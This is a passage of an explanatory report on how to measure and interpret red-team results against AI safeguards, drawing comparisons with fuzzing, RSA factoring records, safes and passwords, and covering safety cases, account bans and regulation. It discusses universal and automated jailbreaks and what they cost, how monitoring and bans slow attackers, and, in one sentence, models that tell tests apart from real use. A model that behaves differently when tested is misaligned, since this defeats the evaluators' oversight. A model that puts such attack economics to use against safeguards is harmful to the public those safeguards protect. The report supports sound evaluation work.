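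Software testers have found similar effects in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until one makes it crash. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* and found problems with the experiments in all of them. Many papers reported too few runs, even though the same fuzzer's results can vary widely between runs. In the team's own experiments, the starting files and the time limit could change which of two fuzzers looked better.

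The count of successes was unreliable too. On one program, a standard method of removing duplicates treated more than 57,000 crashing inputs as distinct, but the team traced them to nine bugs. FAR.AI had a similar problem because many of its successful jailbreaks were versions of the same trick.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how adding machines affects a tester's search for bugs. Across almost 300 open-source programs, twice as many machines could find the same bugs in about half the time. But each additional bug found in the same time might require doubling the number of machines again. At that rate, a tester who finds 20 bugs a day with one machine would need 32 machines to find 25 a day.

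As with Best-of-N jailbreaking, fuzzing makes slower progress over time because it succeeds on the easiest targets first. If the remaining bugs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of rarity, each doubling of the number of random inputs reveals the same small number of new bugs. A long campaign that finds no new bugs is good evidence that the same fuzzer won't find more soon. It is weaker evidence about a different fuzzer, which may easily generate inputs that the first one almost never tries.

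### The RSA records of 2026

In February 2020, a research team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number that the company RSA Laboratories had published as a challenge. In UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, team member Nadia Heninger argues that people need regular factoring records to update their recommendations on key size. But RSA Laboratories had ended its prizes in 2007 because researchers by then better understood how strong such keys were, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*.

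The record stayed at 829 bits for more than six years, then rose twice in 16 days. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. Weis's announcement, *RSA-896* (2026), credits Claude and gives the number and its two factors. The table combines the efforts listed on *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, with the relative work the formula predicts.

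| Number | Size | Reported effort | Predicted work, relative to RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | about 2,700 processor core-years | 1 |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | about 13.5 GPU-years | 2.6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | about 30 GPU-years | 6.7 |

Neither new record needed a new factoring algorithm. Lu used the number field sieve and CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the 2020 record, as kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, explains in a summary of Lu's account. Cognition's AI agents, called Devin, helped move the heaviest calculations to graphics processors and tune them. Lu estimates that this made sieving, the longest stage, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. Weis also used AI to adapt existing software, and the run took ten days, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

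Even the idea of using graphics processors was old. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* had moved one demanding step of the number field sieve to a graphics processor when the factoring record was still 768 bits. The remaining work was mostly engineering, and the agents did much of it.

The estimated difficulty of factoring an 896-bit number was therefore the same in October as in August, and only the demonstrated record had changed. By the formula, an 862-bit number needed only 2.6 times the work of RSA-250, or about 7,000 core-years with the software of 2020. A large computing centre could have managed that, so the record probably lasted as long as it did because few people seriously tried to break it. Someone who treated the record as a measure of difficulty would have wrongly concluded in August that nobody could factor an 862-bit number.

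Anyone can check a record by multiplying the two factors, but the attacker's effort is much harder to check. Scientific American initially reported that Lu seemed to have used no AI, which Lu's own account later corrected. The cost is also disputed. Lu estimated it at about $414,000 at market prices but said the run had no marginal cost because it used spare computing power. A commenter on Hacker News objected that modern machines draw more electricity when busy, so the spare capacity wasn't free.

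Bits of security don't reflect such a fall in price, because they measure the number of operations, not the cost of each one. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times the work of breaking RSA-896. At Lu's prices, that would cost about $28 million, which some governments and large companies could afford. The site estimates that a 2,048-bit key takes 35 billion times the work of RSA-896, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers a key of that size out of reach for ordinary computers.

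Better theoretical bounds on factoring time don't always lead to new factoring records. In October 2026, Rousseau proved in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* a much lower upper bound on the time needed to factor a number N without random choices. The previous bound grew roughly as the fifth root of N, while the new one grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. This is a large theoretical advance, but the number field sieve already appears to run that fast in practice, and nobody factored a larger RSA number as a result.

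Better methods can also reduce the resources needed for practical attacks. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and factor keys of that size with fewer resources. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. According to daily.dev, a better algorithm and better error correction led Google researchers to cut their estimate of the qubits a quantum computer would need to break 2,048-bit RSA from 20 million to 1 million.

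### Five differences between the fields

The fields differ in whether there is a theoretical limit on what an attacker can do, what one break is worth, how quickly the defender can repair the damage, whether anyone sees the attempts, and how far a tester can extrapolate from the results.

| Field | Theory of the attacker's effort | What one break gives | Repair | Are attempts visible? | Extrapolation |
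|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Formula for the best known attack | One key | Years to change systems | No | Over a very wide range |
| Safes | None | One safe | Replace the safe | Often, through alarms | None beyond the tested time |
| Biometrics | None | One person's access | Update the detector | Sometimes | Little |
| Stolen password files | Only for randomly chosen passwords | One user's password | Choose a new password | No | For one guessing method |
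| Software bugs | None | Every unpatched copy | Issue an update | Not on the attacker's own copy | For one fuzzer |
| Closed AI models | None | Often a reusable jailbreak | Update filters or training | Yes, to the developer | For one fixed attack |
| Open-weight AI models | None | An altered copy to share | Impossible for existing copies | No | For one fixed attack |

Cryptographic strength is less certain than the formula suggests. Cook points out that proving a problem requires a minimum amount of work is much harder than finding a method that solves it, and that nobody has proved an attacker must factor N to break RSA. Rousseau's proof borrows a technique that had just refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture many researchers had relied on about the difficulty of a large class of problems. An RSA rating, like an AI success rate, therefore depends on the best known attack.

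Cryptographers have a formula that relates key length to the work needed to break a key, and experiments broadly agree with it. It predicts that factoring RSA-896 takes 2.6 times as much work as factoring RSA-260. The reported GPU-years rose 2.2-fold, even though two people ran the calculations with different set-ups. The developers of Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that uses an older factoring method, extrapolated factoring times over 5.5 orders of magnitude to within 50%. The program factors a 100-digit number in 40 minutes on a small, low-power device and in 51 seconds on a data-centre processor. Better hardware reduces the time by a factor that anyone can measure on a small example.

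No such measurable factor connects one jailbreak method to another. SABER can forecast how well Best-of-N will do with ten times as many attempts, but not how much a second technique would help the attacker. Fuzzing and password guessing are closer to AI in this respect, because their forecasts also apply to only one tool at a time.

How much an attacker gains from one break differs even more. Lu's calculation exposed the factors of one number, and an attacker would have to repeat most of it to factor another. A burglar who opens one safe also has to start again on the next, although knowing its weak point would help. Unlike a cracked key, a universal jailbreak can be reused, much as a software bug can.

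AI companies can repair their products faster than cryptographers can. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the US schedule for retiring RSA discourages its use after 2030 and forbids it after 2035 in systems under the standard. New keys also can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change a filter for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

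How well a password holds up depends partly on whether the defender can see and limit the attacker's guesses. A website can lock an account after ten wrong guesses, so even a mediocre password may survive an attack through the sign-in page. If thieves steal the website's password file, they can make trillions of guesses on their own computers without anyone noticing, and they will crack the same password. Closed models with account bans and open-weight models differ in a similar way, so a single robustness figure can't describe both.

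### Which practices carry over

AI testers can report the attackers' tools and time much as safe-makers do. "No universal jailbreak in 40 hours by two experts with their own software and no account bans" is a more useful result than an attack success rate of zero. Like a safe's TL-15 rating, it applies only to the attackers it describes. It also needs a date, because AI attackers find new methods within a month, whereas a safe's owner can usually assume that burglars' tools won't change that quickly.

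The biometric rule of reporting the most successful spoof at each level of effort also suits AI, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. The levels would have to be based on the kinds of effort that matter for AI, such as expertise and access to gradients. Common Criteria's five factors are a good starting list, but its point values don't suit AI because its time scale begins at one day, and most published jailbreaks of AI models took less than that.

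Guidance for evaluating smart cards under Common Criteria uses a better method, with one score for finding an attack and another for repeating it. This distinction matters more for AI than for smart cards, because an attacker may need expensive equipment each time they repeat an attack on a smart card. A single combined score for Davies and colleagues' automated attack would hide how little it cost to run after months of development.

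Testers can also follow Ur and colleagues by combining several well-tuned attacks and counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds. That should catch many weaknesses that a default tool would miss. It may not approximate experts as well as it did for passwords, because a person guessing passwords mostly tries likely words and patterns, while a skilled red-teamer can invent a new approach.

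Bits of security, the measure of strength used in cryptography, can't be applied directly to AI safeguards. A FLOPs count measures the compute one attack used, whereas a bit rating estimates the effort of the best attack a whole field has found in decades of public analysis. No AI safeguard has had that kind of scrutiny, because developers keep many attacks private and replace their models every few months.

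AI developers also lack the cryptographer's ability to allow for mistakes with little extra computation. If an attack on RSA turns out to be a thousand times faster than expected, users with 2,048-bit keys still have a wide margin, and they can choose longer keys with a modest loss of speed. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, doubling the computation spent on adversarial training increased the computation an attacker needed by less than a factor of two.

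## What can a developer or regulator conclude from a red-team result?

Suppose two experts spend a total of 40 hours attacking a chatbot and find no universal jailbreak. If people with their skills find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the developer can be 95% confident that such a person would need at least 13 hours on average to find one. This is an estimate of effort, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how much harm is still likely. Thirteen hours of work may deter a curious teenager but hardly matter to a group that has planned an attack for a year.

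The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this as a problem of choosing a measure of effectiveness and a threshold that corresponds to an acceptable level of risk. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a threshold without estimating risk, by listing the known attacks a model should resist. A more ambitious approach is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

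### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's chatbot could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold, such as a set number of deaths per year.

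Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards the harm, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. Each answer scores between 0 (useless) and 1 (as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards). The developer records how many hours each red-teamer spends getting past the safeguards and how many requests they complete in that time.

An "uplift model" then converts these hours into risk. For any scenario A, the expected harm per year is

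R(A) = a × D × ∫ p_A(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, D is the average damage when an attempt succeeds, f(t) describes how long people are willing to persist, and p_A(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The developer calculates R with the protected chatbot and again with no chatbot. The difference is the risk that the chatbot adds.

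The red-team result enters through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. "Pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards to the chatbot. In this model, safeguards slow a novice's progress but never stop it outright.

A developer needs to know whether a jailbreak can be reused, as well as how long the first one takes to find. For example, a novice who needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day would take 30 days without safeguards. A reusable jailbreak that takes seven hours to find adds about one working day, for a total of 31. If every request needed its own seven-hour jailbreak, the total would be 90 days, even though the time to the first break would be the same.

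### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse a chatbot. If the safeguards resist, 60% of them would keep trying for 10 minutes, but only 2% for seven hours. Suppose also that they would need as long to get through as the experts in the UK AI Security Institute's timings. Raising the time needed from 10 minutes to seven hours would then cut the number who get through each year from 600 to 20.

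To estimate the remaining risk, suppose a person who gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack, while anyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

| | No chatbot | 10-minute safeguard | Seven-hour safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who get through | 0 | 600 | 20 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.118 |
| Attacks added by the chatbot | 0 | 0.54 | 0.018 |

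If the developer's threshold is 0.05 added attacks per year, the seven-hour safeguard passes. With the same red-team result, it would fail if there were 5,000 would-be misusers instead of 1,000, or if 10% of the original 1,000 were willing to persist for seven hours. Either change would raise the added risk to 0.09 attacks per year.

The expert timings probably understate the improvement for novices working alone, because only the 10-minute break used an attack they could copy.

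But the fall from 600 to 20 may exaggerate how many serious attackers the safeguard deters. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, because they assume that shorter ones fail. Someone prepared to spend months on a weapon is unlikely to give up after a few hours of jailbreaking, so most of the 580 people who drop out may never have been dangerous.

### How well the premises hold up

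Clymer and colleagues assume that the chatbot adds significant risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. Experts would have to confirm this by testing what the model can do. The assumption is easier to justify for a weapon that takes months to build than for cyberattacks, which can take many forms and may need only a few answers from the chatbot. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is difficult to make when the routes to harm are numerous or fast.

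The test requests also have to resemble what attackers would ask. The model assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the chatbot has safeguards. A real attacker could look up a blocked answer elsewhere, so blocking half the requests may remove much less than half of the danger. On the other hand, red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, while an attacker following a plan needs particular answers at particular times, so the test may overstate the danger.

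Another premise is that red-teamers are, on average, more competent than individual novices and have at least as many resources. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring skilled contractors, paying them bonuses for successful attacks and excluding anyone with shares in the company. Red-teamers should also be able to buy jailbreaks on black markets if novices could. These precautions are sensible, but a red team that is better than the average novice may still be worse than the best of 10,000 people, and others could copy that person's jailbreak.

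The model must also behave the same way in the test as it does for customers. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues dismissed the risk that a model might pretend to be safe during testing, partly because models didn't seem able to do so reliably. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A developer would therefore need stronger evidence that its model behaves the same way in both.

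Surveys of experts supply most of the estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would persist and how much damage they could do. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. It treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a chatbot that makes an attack seem achievable might encourage more people to try. Developers can choose cautious values, but if four estimates that are multiplied together are each three times too high, the calculated risk is 81 times too high. The developer may then withhold a safe product.

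### Shared and automated jailbreaks

The uplift model treats attempts as independent, which stops being true once someone publishes a jailbreak. In the example, 20 people get past the stronger safeguard. If each has a 5% chance of publishing their method, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If others can then copy it in 10 minutes, the number who can get through returns to 600. Hobbyists and researchers who intend no harm may also publish jailbreaks, so the number of people searching for them can be much larger than the number of would-be misusers.

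The damage then depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose attempts occur evenly through the year and each person needs only one session with the chatbot. A public jailbreak that keeps working for 30 days would raise the year's total from 20 people to about 68. If the developer fixed it in three days, the total would be about 25.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every day, keeps red-teaming after release and promises to bring any excessive risk back down within a month, by restricting access if necessary. They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed a long time to carry out the harm, so a month's delay was acceptable.

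That reassurance applies only to slow kinds of harm. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts.

Automation makes human persistence matter less. A program may search for seven hours after its owner spends 10 minutes setting it up. A novice with $30,000 could afford the $330 in queries that Davies and colleagues' automated attack needed. If someone published a similar program, a novice might need only minutes of their own time to break a safeguard rated at seven hours of expert work. The developer would then need to estimate how much money and how many queries and accounts an attack requires, rather than how many hours of work.

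### Whether to count account bans

Tests can also understate a safeguard's protection. Companies may suspend accounts, limit how quickly users can send requests and have staff review suspicious conversations, but testers often use accounts exempt from these measures. The exemption makes sense because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, and their results vary more.

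Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of account bans separately. The main red team keeps its accounts even when the developer would have banned them, but the developer tells the testers about each ban and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

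Suppose a seven-hour search would have led to 10 bans. If each new account takes two hours to set up, the attacker needs 27 hours. If they can buy each account in 10 minutes, they need less than nine. How much bans slow an attacker therefore depends heavily on the market for accounts, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

If an evaluation left out bans entirely, a company that enforces its rules would look no safer than one that doesn't. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* criticises current evaluations for largely focusing on the model and neglecting access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

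However, bans hinder the search for a jailbreak much more than its later use, because an attacker whose jailbreak already works may never trigger an alarm. If the same classifier blocks answers and alerts the reviewers, one jailbreak can defeat both protections. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to detect, such as when attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions in separate conversations. They also warn that enforcement can hinder useful safety research.

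Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model may "shop around" for another that helps them. This complicates the safety case, because in the scenario without the developer's chatbot, attackers could still use a competitor's. If a competitor's model is easy to break, a new model may add little risk even if its own safeguards are weak. But many small additions can add up to a large increase in risk, as with successive open-weight releases.

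A developer can reasonably treat bans as protection against attackers who have to find their own jailbreak, but should give them much less weight against attackers who copy one. Reporting how much effort an attack takes with and without bans would let readers judge both cases.

### The Institute's principles

The UK AI Security Institute recommends a five-step process that doesn't depend on a particular risk model:

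1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that control access and keep protection effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-teaming results, tests with existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect or review some of this evidence.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may appear after release.
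5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The Institute encourages developers to share the final explanation with outside reviewers and to publish a version without sensitive details. The five-step process makes it harder to present a single success rate as proof of safety. But the requirements in the first step can come from a company's own policies, so a company with lax policies could complete every step and still release a poorly protected model. Outside reviewers therefore need to examine the requirements as well as the test results.

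### What frameworks and rules ask for

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe AI risks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that companies using such frameworks typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities first and then its safeguards, and that outside assessors can help confirm a company's claims.

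Laws increasingly refer to these frameworks, so *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 of them against 65 criteria and examines what they commit companies to do.

The European Union has more specific expectations. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that they should keep assessing whether their safeguards work. The European Commission says this part of the code concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, these providers must submit a report on its risks, safeguards and external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

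The code also requires testers to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company that expects misuse by lone novices rather than organised groups could therefore justify a weaker test. A regulator should check that assumption before looking at the success rate.

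International guidance on safeguard testing is less developed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It notes that the European code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but its own advice excludes red-teaming of safeguards.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing the method, the exact system tested and the uncertainty of the results, while withholding details that could aid misuse. The evaluator SecureBio follows a standard under which it tests model versions close to the one customers will use, and also asks for a version without safeguards.

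### The minimum a red-team report needs

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and found that organisations use different threat models, attempt budgets and judges, which makes their results hard to compare. They call for testers to report results at attempt budgets set in advance. The table lists the minimum information a reader needs to interpret a result. Its entries are invented.

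| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Access, including which safeguards were active | Outputs only; all classifiers on; accounts exempt from bans |
| Tools | The team's own search program and one open-weight attacking model |
| Expertise | Two specialists and ten people with no jailbreaking experience |
| Budget, fixed in advance | 40 hours and 50,000 requests per person |
| Stopping rule | Everyone uses the full budget, even after finding a break |
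| Judge and its error rates | A language model that missed 15% of successes and wrongly flagged 2% of failures in a human check |
| Results at several budgets | Universal jailbreaks found by no one after one hour, one specialist after 10 hours and both after 40 |

The budget and stopping rule prevent a company from choosing a flattering result afterwards. If a red team finds a break once every 100 hours on average, a 40-hour test has a 67% chance of finding nothing. If the company runs five such tests, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one will find nothing, and the company could publish only that one. It should therefore also report how many tests it ran.

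Results at several budgets let readers with different concerns use the same report. A regulator worried about casual misuse can look at the novices' results after one hour, while one worried about organised groups can look at the specialists' results after 40 hours. The safety case also needs results at several budgets, because its calculation uses the whole relationship between attackers' time and their success.

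None of this information reveals how a jailbreak works. Timm and colleagues removed such details from their public report and offered the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers on request.
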